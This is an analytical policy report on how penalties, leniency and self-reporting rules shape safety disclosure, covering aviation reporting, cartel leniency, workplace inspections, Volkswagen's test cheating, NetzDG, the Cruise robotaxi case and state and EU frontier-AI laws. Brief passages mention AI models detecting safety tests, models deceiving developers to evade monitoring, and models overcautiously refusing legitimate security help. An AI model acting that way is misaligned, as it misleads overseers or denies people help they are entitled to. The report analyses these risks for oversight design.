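In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles airport, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same landing instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA's crews.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, responded by inviting pilots to report mistakes and near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licenses, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, began collecting the reports through the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

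Suppose a pilot strays from the altitude a controller assigned and reports it to NASA within ten days. NASA's analysts read the report, remove her name and return the slip that identified her, which she keeps as proof that she filed. The FAA cannot use the report to punish her. If it learns of the mistake in another way, such as from radar, it can still record that she broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her license. She gets this protection only if the mistake was inadvertent and did not show a lack of competence, and if the FAA has not found her in violation in the previous five years.

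Crimes and accidents are excluded, and NASA passes reports of them to the authorities with the names attached. Immunity for crimes would let someone plan a deliberate violation and a report together. Accidents are usually obvious and have their own investigators, so immunity would waive a penalty for information the government would probably get anyway. A near miss, however, may leave no trace except in the memories of the people involved.

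The ASRS protects a pilot who almost causes a disaster, whereas the EPA's Audit Policy excludes a violation that "may have presented" a serious danger, even if it caused no harm. As of 2000, the EPA had never used that exclusion to refuse leniency, but a firm that discovered a serious danger could not be sure it never would. The aviation rule would therefore give an AI developer much more reason than the EPA's to report a flaw found in a model before release.

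The Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) operates within individual airlines. Employees report to a committee with one member each from the airline, the FAA and usually the employees' union, and the committee tries to agree on what to do. The FAA takes no punitive action on a report the committee accepts, but the employee may have to complete extra training and can lose the protection by refusing. The program excludes crimes, drug and alcohol use, falsification and intentional disregard for safety. NASA's analysts can call a pilot with questions only until they remove her name, but the committee continues to know who reported. The committee can also press the airline to change its procedures.

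Both programs mainly protect individual employees, so they are a closer model for protecting an AI company's engineers than for protecting the company, whose interests may differ from the engineers'.

### What the number of reports can prove

The ASRS receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. A single report can show that a hazard exists, and several that describe the same confusing runway sign are a good reason to replace it. But NASA warns that the counts cannot show how common a hazard is, because people choose whether to report. A pilot whose mistake appeared on a controller's radar has more reason to want immunity than one whose mistake nobody else saw, so visible mistakes are probably overrepresented. A count still gives the minimum number of incidents if the reports are accurate and analysts have removed duplicates.

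An increase in reports may reflect more mistakes or more candor. A measure that does not depend on people's willingness to report, such as random inspections or automatic flight recordings, would help distinguish the two. If reports rise while the mistakes found this way stay level, people have probably become more candid.

Reporting a problem also doesn't ensure that anyone fixes it. In January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, reviewed voluntary reports and FAA data on encounters there between airliners and helicopters from 2011 to 2024. It reported that at least once a month, a helicopter had come close enough to an airliner to trigger the airliner's collision-avoidance alarm. This information was available before the accident, but the FAA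 did not close the helicopter route until afterward.

### The race to confess to a cartel

A cartel is a group of companies that secretly agree not to compete, for example by fixing prices. The US Justice Department gives immunity from criminal prosecution to the first member that confesses and cooperates, and protects that company's cooperating employees. The second company to confess can at best negotiate a lighter sentence. Customers can still sue the company that received immunity, but since 2004 it can limit what it owes them to the harm it caused, instead of three times the harm, if it helps them with their lawsuit.

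Suppose a company earns $30 million from a cartel, the fine is $100 million, and the Justice Department has a 10% chance of uncovering the cartel by itself. If the company trusts the other members, it expects to lose $10 million in fines and come out $20 million ahead by staying. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that another member will confess, its chance of being fined rises to 55%, so it expects to lose $55 million and would do better to confess first. Each member can make the same calculation about the others, so even a rumor of disloyalty can start a race to confess.

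The department had offered leniency since 1978 but received only about one application a year. In August 1993 it made immunity automatic for the first company to come forward before an investigation began, and possible even after one had begun. Applications rose to more than one a month.

That increase alone does not show that cartels became rarer. In *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009), Miller tested whether they did, using all the cartel cases the department brought over about 20 years from 1985. If leniency helps the authorities catch existing cartels, discoveries should jump soon after it begins. If it also deters companies from forming new ones, discoveries should later fall below their original level, because fewer cartels remain to be found. Miller found both the jump and the later fall. His model's estimates imply that the 1993 change raised the rate at which the authorities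 detected cartels by 62% and lowered the rate at which companies formed them by 59%.

This is much stronger evidence than a count of confessions, but nobody can observe the cartels that were never caught, so the estimates depend on the model. The policy also changed only once, for the whole country. Cartel fines were rising in the same period, which could explain some of the deterrence, and companies may have become better at hiding their cartels.

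### Whether a single developer faces a race

Leniency works on cartels mainly because each member fears that another will confess first. An AI developer that hides its own test result has little reason for that fear, because it has no accomplice in another company and its rivals usually don't know about the result. If it expects the regulator to find nothing, it can wait. Prosecutors do offer leniency to companies that acted alone, but the offer can't create the fear of a co-conspirator's confession. According to McDermott's *DOJ or OIG?*, the Justice Department released its first department-wide policy on corporate self-disclosure on March 10, 2026, covering nearly all crimes except antitrust violations.

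The company's own employees can create a weaker kind of race to report. Angelucci and Han study corporate crime when an employee may come forward with incriminating evidence before any accident happens. Similarly, under the Audit Policy, a firm gets no leniency if a whistleblower reaches the government first.

Suppose a developer faces a $20 million fine for hiding a dangerous test result, or $5 million if it reports itself. If the regulator has a 10% chance of finding out unaided, the expected fine for hiding the result is $2 million, so the developer keeps quiet. Now suppose that two engineers know about the result and that each has an independent 10% chance of telling the regulator. The chance of discovery rises to about 27% and the expected fine to $5.4 million, so the developer reports itself. With only one such engineer, the chance would be 19% and the expected fine $3.8 million, so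 the developer would still keep quiet.

A developer could therefore escape the race by telling fewer people about its tests, or by not running them. Cartel leniency doesn't have this problem, because companies that fix prices already know what they have done. Miller's results show that leniency can get firms to reveal wrongdoing they know about, but we can learn little from them about whether it gets firms to investigate a suspicion.

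A cartel also tends to collapse once a member confesses, whereas a dangerous model stays dangerous after its developer reports it. A leniency rule for developers would need a deadline for repairs, like the EPA's 60-day deadline, and a way to check that the repairs worked.

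## What do heavy penalties make firms do?

Leniency attracts firms only if they fear the ordinary penalty. Some of the best evidence on whether inspections and fines change firms' behavior comes from workplace safety, because two American regulators randomly chose some of the workplaces they inspected.

About half of workplace inspections follow an accident or a complaint, which makes their effect hard to measure. Inspected workplaces tend to be more dangerous to begin with, and after a bad year injuries usually fall whether or not an inspector comes. But from 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly selected some workplaces in hazardous industries to inspect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that the agency could have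 inspected but did not. Injuries at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4% relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. These estimates are imprecise, and the fall in injuries could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 18%. The improvement seemed to last at least five years.

The researchers counted workers' compensation claims instead of injuries in firms' own logs. Levine (2012) explained in testimony to Congress that inspectors often make firms keep more complete logs, which can make an inspection appear to cause injuries. The researchers detected no harm to jobs, sales or credit ratings from the inspections. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had disappeared, compared with 5.6% of the others. Levine estimated very roughly that each inspection saved $230,000 in medical costs, lost earnings and lost production over five years.

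The Department of Labor's review of *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* rates its causal evidence as only moderate, although Levine likened the study to a clinical trial. The researchers did not have the list from which Cal/OSHA drew its random sample, so they picked the comparison firms themselves. This is less worrying because the inspected and comparison firms had similar injury trends before the inspections. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) later found a very similar result for random inspections by the federal regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, they report 9% fewer serious injuries over the five years after an inspection.

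In *The Effectiveness of Environmental Monitoring and Enforcement*, Gray and Shimshack (2011) reviewed the research on polluters and found that inspections and penalties consistently reduce later violations, both at the firms targeted and at others. Enforcement also reduces emissions, so firms are doing more than improving their paperwork.

### Does the inspection or the fine do the work?

In the deterrence condition given earlier, doubling the chance of detection has the same effect as doubling the fine. The evidence is harder to interpret. The federal inspections took place between 2001 and 2010, when OSHA could charge at most $7,000 for an ordinary serious violation, a limit that EHS Today reports had not changed since 1990. Fines that small probably don't explain the whole improvement. Inspectors also point out hazards that managers may not have noticed, and a visit may make managers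 take safety more seriously for a while.

The possibility of a fine still seems to matter. A review of 43 studies, led by the economist Emile Tompa, found that inspections reduced injuries only if they led to penalties, according to Canadian Occupational Safety. Some of that difference may arise because inspectors fine the workplaces that have the most to fix.

*Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) followed 217 American pulp and paper mills from 1988 to 1996. One additional fine in a state cut the rate of water pollution violations there by about two-thirds over the next year, and other mills in the state responded almost as strongly as the fined mill. An additional inspection reduced violations far less, and formal warnings and orders had no detectable effect.

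The mills' reporting duties probably explain why. Each mill had to report its own emissions every month, and employees who falsified a report could go to prison. Regulators therefore already knew about most violations but punished few, so every mill in the state learned from a fine that the regulator had become stricter. (The study relies on the mills' own reports, but Shimshack and Ward found no sign that mills reported higher emissions when an inspector was present.) A fine on one AI developer might similarly lead others to expect stricter enforcement of duties that outsiders can check, such as publishing a framework, but it might do so less for internal tests.

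Earnhart and Friesen (2023), in *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, compared how the likelihood and severity of punishment affected wastewater pollution from chemical plants. Where punishment was already fairly likely and severe, increasing either reduced pollution, and increasing the likelihood worked better. Where both were low, increasing either was counterproductive. Slightly raising a fine that few firms expect to pay may therefore achieve nothing.

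Large fines can also harm workers. *Heterogeneous Effects of Regulatory Enforcement* (Watson, 2025) finds that high OSHA fines reduced employment at the plants that paid them and made the plants more likely to close, while low fines had the opposite effect. A fine's deterrent effect on other firms also tends to fade, though the evidence for this is weaker (Shimshack, 2007, *Monitoring, Enforcement, & Environmental Compliance*). Regular modest fines may therefore deter firms better than one very large fine every decade.

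### Passing the test without becoming cleaner

A penalty for failing a test gives a firm a reason to pass the test, but not always a reason to make its product safer. Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected laboratory emissions tests from signals such as steering and speed. The software ran the pollution controls fully during the tests but weakened them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University noticed the discrepancy by driving cars with measuring equipment on board, and the EPA made the cheating public in September 2015.

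The law already allowed penalties of up to $37,500 per car, or about $18 billion for the 482,000 cars the EPA first identified. Volkswagen still cheated for years, presumably because it expected its cars to keep passing. In 2017 it pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, on top of larger sums for buying back cars and compensating owners. A larger fine for failing the laboratory test would have given Volkswagen more reason to use the cheating software, which would have been nearly useless if the company had faced a realistic chance of a road test.

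Firms and local governments can also behave well only when they are monitored. Under the Clean Air Act, many air monitors take a sample once every six days, on a public schedule. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) uses satellite data, which also cover the days between samples, to show that the air near these monitors is significantly worse on unmonitored days. The gap comes from short reductions in pollution on monitored days, especially when a city is at high risk of violating the standard. Cities also issue more air quality warnings on monitored days, so local governments may be helping to coordinate the reductions. According to the American Economic Association, the areas with the largest gaps tend to have a lot of wood product manufacturing and mining.

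Another way to pass is to switch off the monitor. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) tested whether any of more than 1,300 monitors tended to shut down when the local government's own forecasts predicted bad air. They found clusters of monitors that did in 14 metropolitan areas.

A developer could similarly prepare a model to pass a known safety test without making it safer in ordinary use. Some AI models also detect tests, which can make the results misleading even if the developer is honest. Unannounced tests and checks on models already in use would help, just as road tests exposed Volkswagen.

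### Removing lawful posts to be safe

Germany's Network Enforcement Act, known as NetzDG, took effect in October 2017 and applied in full from January 2018. It required large social networks to remove obviously illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint and other illegal posts generally within seven days. A company that systematically failed to do so faced a fine of up to €50 million.

NetzDG set no fine for removing lawful posts, so a platform that was unsure about a post had reason to delete it, as with copyright complaints under Section 512. Critics predicted that the law would lead platforms to delete large amounts of lawful speech.

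YouTube and Twitter left up most of the content that people complained about. According to their first reports, YouTube removed 27% of the items reported to it under the law in the first half of 2018, and Twitter removed 11%. A single mistake did not trigger a fine, which may have reduced the pressure to delete. But many of the removals could still have been wrongful, because the removal rates don't show how many complaints were justified. The German government's 2020 evaluation lacked the data to judge whether platforms were making the right decisions, according to the University of Mannheim's *Data-driven Analysis of Hate Speech on German Twitter*.

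NetzDG seems to have reduced hate speech. Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, found that posts became less hateful after the law, and that anti-refugee hate crimes fell by 1% for each standard deviation of exposure to far-right social media. In a 2023 version of the study, the toxicity of far-right users' tweets about refugees fell by 4%. These effects are modest, but they suggest that the penalty led platforms to do more than compliance paperwork.

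People also used the moderated platforms more after the law, so heavier moderation does not seem to have driven users away. In *Moderating Without Censuring*, Schwarz and Jiménez-Durán conclude that the law reduced hate without harming public debate. That seems a little too confident, because nobody has counted the lawful posts that platforms removed. In *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation*, Müller and Schwarz (2025) accept that removing posts may distort what people say online.

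The EU's Digital Services Act, which has largely replaced NetzDG since 2024, allows fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. It also requires platforms to give users reasons for a removal and a way to appeal, so a company can now break the law by handling removals carelessly. Under the act, platforms do not lose their liability protection merely because they voluntarily search for illegal content, which avoids some of the disadvantage that Section 512 creates for platforms that search.

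An AI law could also lead firms to overcomply. If developers face fines only for failing to report incidents, they may send the regulator so many trivial reports that its staff overlook the serious ones. If they face fines only for harmful answers, their models may refuse to help people who are trying to secure a hospital's network.

### Leaving things out of the record

Facebook's first NetzDG report listed complaints about only 1,704 items, compared with more than 200,000 each for YouTube and Twitter. Facebook had counted only complaints made through a special, hard-to-find form and left out those made through its ordinary reporting tool. In July 2019 Germany's Federal Office of Justice fined Facebook €2 million because the incomplete report gave the public a misleading picture of the complaints. The office did not need to decide whether Facebook had left any particular illegal post online.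 Facebook responded that the law was unclear.

Penalties for bad records can make firms disclose a lot of missing information. According to Levine, in the late 1980s OSHA imposed multimillion-dollar fines on a few large manufacturing plants for poor record-keeping. Reported injury rates at very large plants then more than doubled, probably because the plants had started recording injuries they would previously have left out.

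Removing measurement from the control of people it might embarrass can have a similar effect. China automated its air pollution monitors because it suspected local tampering. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) found that reported particle pollution rose by 35% immediately after the switch and stayed higher. Automation works less well for AI incidents, because somebody usually has to recognize that an event was dangerous and describe it.

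### What Cruise told its regulators

The closest precedent in AI involves Cruise, a robotaxi company 80% owned by General Motors (GM). On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which also hit her and then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and did not detect that she was underneath. The car then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She suffered serious injuries.

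Cruise later hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate what it had told officials. According to the firm's report, which Cruise (2024) made public, more than 100 employees had learned of the dragging before the company briefed officials the next day. They included senior leaders and some of the people who gave the briefings. Cruise planned to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging and let it "speak for itself", so nobody mentioned the dragging aloud unless officials asked. What people learned depended on which briefing they attended:

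- The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, heard a summary that left out the dragging. Technical problems kept that part of the video from playing.
- California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which had issued Cruise's driverless permit, said that Cruise showed it only part of the accident. Quinn Emanuel could not establish which video Cruise played, but thought that the full one was more likely and that a poor internet connection had interfered.
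- The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates ride-hailing and other passenger carriers, declined an offer to see the full video, according to Cruise's employees.
- San Francisco's police, fire and transport departments saw the full video and discussed the dragging with Cruise.
- Journalists saw a clip that ended before the Cruise car hit the woman.

Insurance Journal's *GM's Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess in Hopes of Returning to Roads* (2024) reports that two people familiar with the video said the dragging was easy to overlook, so even officials who saw the whole video could have missed it. Cruise's staff were preoccupied with correcting early news stories that blamed their car for the first collision. They kept giving journalists the incomplete account after they knew about the dragging, and a spokesman wrote to colleagues that the company had "no obligation to share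 anything with the press."

The written reports are harder to excuse. On the afternoon after the crash, Cruise sent NHTSA a required report that had to describe events before, during and after the collision but did not mention the dragging. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video the same day but did not correct the omission in a second report ten days after the crash, according to the Justice Department's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Smith (2024), a law professor who studies automated driving, notes that Cruise's 30-day report did mention the dragging.

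The omission was discovered because Cruise had told some agencies more than others. The DMV said it learned of the dragging from another government agency, and on October 24 it suspended Cruise's driverless permit. Cruise then stopped its cars across the United States. In November it recalled its software to fix the fault that had caused the dragging. Its chief executive left, and in December so did nine other employees, including leaders of its legal and government affairs teams.

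The fines came later. Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* reports the settlement with the Public Utilities Commission, and *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* gives the amount of NHTSA's fine.

| Authority | Sanction | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| California DMV, October 2023 | Suspension of driverless permit | In part, failure to disclose the dragging |
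| Public Utilities Commission, 2024 | $112,500 | Alleged cover-up |
| NHTSA, September 2024 | $1.5 million | Incomplete reports |
| Justice Department, November 2024 | $500,000 criminal fine and a three-year agreement | False report in a federal investigation |

Under the agreement, prosecutors will drop the criminal charge if Cruise cooperates, runs a safety compliance program and reports on it every year. They credited Cruise for a thorough internal investigation, for publishing the results and for sharing some privileged documents. But Cruise did not report itself, and offered to cooperate only after learning that the government was investigating.

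Quinn Emanuel had found no proof that Cruise's staff meant to mislead regulators in the briefings. Ten months later, Cruise admitted to filing the written report with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the federal investigation. The finding and the admission concern different communications, so they can both be true. But Smith also points out that Cruise and GM were both clients of the law firm, and that the firm's report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but omits GM's.

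### Punishing the crash or punishing the report

A penalty for the crash would have been hard to fully justify, because a human driver hit the woman first and threw her in front of Cruise's car. The car then dragged her, which exposed a fault in its software, but Cruise left the dragging out of its first written report. An official who knew only what that report described would have had little reason to demand a repair. The penalty for the false report therefore protected information that could prevent another injury, though it did not compensate the woman.

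A penalty for the crash alone can also make hiding more attractive. Suppose that disclosing a fault will cost a company $10 million in penalties, repairs and lost business. If it hides the fault, there is a 50% chance that the regulator finds out and the company has to pay the $10 million anyway. Hiding then costs it only $5 million on average. Doubling the cost of disclosure to $20 million, perhaps by raising the penalty for the crash, doubles the expected saving from silence to $10 million. A separate penalty for the false report reverses the choice if

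*penalty for the false report > cost of disclosure × chance of escaping detection ÷ chance of detection*

In the first case, the penalty has to exceed $10 million. In the second, it has to exceed $20 million.

By this measure, the fines on Cruise were small, at about $2.1 million in total. Even with an 80% chance that regulators would find out, fines of that size would make disclosure cheaper than concealment only if disclosure cost the company less than about $8.4 million. The suspension and the national shutdown that followed cost Cruise much more than the fines, and press reports put its settlement with the injured woman at $8 million or more. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, although it attributed the decision to the cost of expansion and growing competition.

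GM had itself paid a far larger penalty for a similar failure. In 2015 it agreed to forfeit $900 million after admitting that it had not disclosed a deadly safety defect to its US regulator and customers, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Attorney of the Southern District of New York Announces Criminal Charges*. The paper mills in Shimshack and Ward's study learned from their neighbors' fines within a year. But eight years after its owner's penalty, Cruise, which Quinn Emanuel found operated largely independently of GM, still relied on a video to explain its crash to regulators.

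A penalty for false reports also applies only to what a firm knows. Cruise's car recorded the accident automatically, and by morning the company had footage that contradicted its report. A developer that never tests a suspicious model has no such record and can truthfully report that it knows of no danger.

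## What do AI safety laws require, and what do they threaten?

The AI safety laws that three US states have passed since 2025 require frontier developers to publish documents and report serious incidents. They punish missing or misleading information, but none of them fines a developer simply for releasing a dangerous model. Regulators took a similar approach with Cruise, which they fined mostly for incomplete or false reports.

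Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, as the first law of its kind in the United States. Two later laws copy much of its wording: New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, whose final text is the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315. The European Union's AI Act (2024) is much broader and includes a chapter on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots.

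| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits a year later | Duties August 2, 2025; fines August 2, 2026 |
| Heavier duties fall on | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations, with annual revenue over $500 million | Same as California | Same as California | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
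| Must publish | Safety framework; report on each new model | Same as California | Same, plus a redacted audit report | Summary of training data |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Outside audit | No | No | Every year | No, but the Commission can evaluate models itself |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
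| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General | European Commission |
| New right for injured people to sue | No | No | No | No |

In December 2026, SB 53 is the only one of the state laws in force. The EU's duties also apply, although models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York has anything like the Illinois audit.

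The three state laws expressly leave existing legal remedies in place, so the patient injured in the hospital attack could still sue for negligence. In Europe, a separate product liability directive adopted in 2024 makes software companies strictly liable for injuries caused by defective products they put on the market after December 9, 2026.

### What developers have to disclose

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a frontier AI framework covering ten subjects, including how it decides whether a model is dangerously capable, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects its models from theft. With each new model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. Every three months, it normally sends the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. The law does not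 specify which tests to run or how safe a model has to be.

Developers must also report "critical safety incidents", which all three states define in the same way:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), and this leads to death or injury;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
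- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk must also arise from the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

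The flaw the two engineers noticed would not be a reportable incident, because the model had only written attack code during testing. The later attack probably would not be one either, because a criminal directed it and it injured only one patient. NASA's program for pilots does roughly the opposite, protecting reports of near misses but not of accidents. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, late amendments to SB 53 narrowed some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm.

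The reporting deadlines run from when the developer learns of an incident. In California, the 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. In Illinois, the 72 hours start when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, and New York uses a similar test. All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The reports are exempt from public records requests, but the laws do not stop an injured person's lawyers from seeking them in court.

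The engineers could go to the authorities themselves, but SB 53's new whistleblower protection might not cover them. It applies only to employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents, and only if they reasonably believe that the company has broken the law or that a catastrophic risk creates a specific and substantial danger. Illinois gives the same protection to the same group, but its general whistleblower law also protects other employees who tell the government about a substantial and specific danger to public safety. RAISE adds no whistleblower protection.

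### What the penalties punish

Under SB 53, a large developer can face a civil penalty for failing to publish or submit a required document, failing to report an incident, making a false or misleading statement, or not following its own framework. RAISE penalizes the same violations, and SB 315 adds failing to get an audit.

None of the three lists includes unsafe conduct. Suppose a developer's framework lets senior managers approve the release of a model that has failed a cyberattack test. If they approve it and publish the result, the developer has followed its framework, and the state has no obvious ground for a fine even if the decision was reckless. An earlier version of RAISE, S. 6953-B, would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped that rule.

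The EU comes closer to punishing unsafe conduct. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate those risks and to test the models, including by trying to provoke bad behavior. The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to do this, and can require the provider to restrict or withdraw a model.

The state rules on false statements cover what a developer says about catastrophic risk and, for a large developer, about whether it follows its framework. They exempt a statement only if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. A developer might sincerely believe that its model cannot help attack hospitals, but if it says so without testing the model, a court could still find the statement unreasonable. The rules therefore give developers some reason to test a model before reassuring people about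 it, though developers can also avoid the risk of a penalty by saying less.

Frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less must also report incidents and not make false statements about catastrophic risk. But in all three states, the civil penalties for these violations apply only to large developers.

### Do these laws reward vague promises?

A penalty for breaking a self-written safety framework can punish a developer for promising too much. Suppose one developer promises 200 hours of expert testing for cyberattack capabilities before each release, and another promises to test "as appropriate". If the first does 150 hours and the second does 20, only the first has clearly broken its promise. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise both developers to promise only "appropriate" testing.

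The laws limit this problem in different ways. New York requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while California and Illinois require only a description of how it "approaches" them. In all three states, a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so outsiders can see when it withdraws a promise. Publication does not help if the first version was already vague, and the laws do not clearly stop a developer from changing its framework just before it would have violated the old version.

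The Illinois audit mainly checks whether a developer has complied with its own framework and the law's other requirements. A vague framework is easy to comply with, but the auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, which could reveal that nobody is responsible for a vaguely worded promise.

Developers are probably tempted to keep their promises vague, since companies at greater risk of shareholder lawsuits also worded their warnings more cautiously. But the maximum fine for a first broken promise is only $1 million, which gives a large developer little reason to rewrite its framework. It may worry more that plaintiffs will use its promises to help prove negligence.

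### How large the fines are

A $1 million fine is 0.2% of $500 million, the revenue at which the heavier state duties begin. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, it is 0.005%. If the state catches one violation in ten, the expected fine is at most $100,000. The Attorney General might find several violations in one episode, but the state laws do not say that each day of a violation counts separately. (New York and Illinois do charge $1,000 a day for failing to register.)

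Legislators considered much larger penalties. Late amendments to SB 53 cut its maximum penalty from $10 million, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York reduced its penalties from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. SB 1047, a stricter California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have capped penalties at 10% of the cost of the computing power involved for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a model that used $200 million of computing power, the limits would have been $20 million and $60 million.

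The EU's maximum fine rises with a company's worldwide turnover, so a developer with €20 billion in turnover could owe up to €600 million. That is enough to matter to the richest developers, though the Commission still has to discover the violation.

None of the state laws sets a fixed penalty reduction for a developer that reports its own violation. They specify only that the penalty depends on the violation's severity, so a developer that discovers it has broken its framework cannot know what it would gain by reporting it.

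### What the EU offers developers that sign its code

The AI Act sets out its duties in general terms, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) explains one way to meet them. Signing the code is voluntary. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, while developers that do not sign must do so in some other way. The Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories follow the code, which should mean fewer requests for information, and the act requires it to consider their commitments when it sets a fine. In this report's terms, the code is a limited safe harbor from the regulator. It does not protect signatories from lawsuits, and by its own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

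Its conditions are more specific than those in the state laws. A signatory must define measurable levels of risk in its framework and usually has to bring in independent evaluators. It must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, and a death within ten days. A developer that signs therefore has less room for a vague framework but more certainty about what the Commission expects.

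### The federal FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, would replace much of the state system with a federal one. Its lead sponsors, Republican Representative Jay Obernolte and Democratic Representative Lori Trahan, introduced it on July 23, 2026, and the House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It has not become law.

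The bill sorts developers into tiers, and each tier has to meet the requirements of those below it.

| Tier | Revenue over three years | AI development spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model; report incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a framework; get a yearly compliance audit |
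| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire an independent verification organization (IVO) for ongoing assessment |

A company that spends heavily on AI but earns only $100 million a year would be a large developer under the bill but not under the state laws. The bill also counts more events as incidents, including loss of control of a model and theft of its weights, even if nobody is hurt.

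A compliance audit checks whether a developer follows its framework, but an IVO would also judge whether the framework is good enough. The standard is whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill gives no method for comparing the two, so the outcome would depend heavily on the IVO's judgment. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would license IVOs and set minimum requirements for frameworks. These features address the problem of vague promises more directly than any of the state laws do.

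An IVO would report at least every six months. If it finds, for example, that a developer's safeguards against cyberattacks are too weak and recommends a repair, the developer has 14 days to describe in writing what it has done or intends to do. The IVO then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is adequate. The government receives the opinion, and the developer must publish a redacted version of the original assessment. But the bill sets no fine for declining to make the repair, so the developer could pay for the assessment, answer on time and leave the flaw in place, unless the danger was serious enough for an emergency order.

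The Secretary of Commerce could issue such an order to stop or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals if the Secretary makes a new finding. An IVO that discovered an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a willful violator could go to prison for up to ten years. This is the strongest penalty for unsafe conduct in any of these American texts, but it applies only after the government has identified the danger and issued an order.

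Most other violations carry a fine of up to $1 million for each day they continue. Over 30 days, that is up to $30 million, or 6% of a $500 million annual revenue. Daily fines suit duties whose neglect is easy to see, such as hiring an IVO. They may work less well for hidden incidents, because a developer that has concealed one for 100 days could owe $100 million if it confesses, and the bill has no provision for leniency. The rule on false statements is also narrower than the states' version. It covers only statements in a developer's published reports on its models that the developer knows are inaccurate or misleading, so a developer that had not tested its model could give false reassurance without breaking the rule.

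The bill shields only IVOs from liability. People harmed when a catastrophic risk materializes could sue the IVO that assessed the model only for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. The main threat to an IVO would be losing its license. The government would have to revoke it if a model the IVO had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. An IVO would therefore have a good reason to put its concerns in writing.

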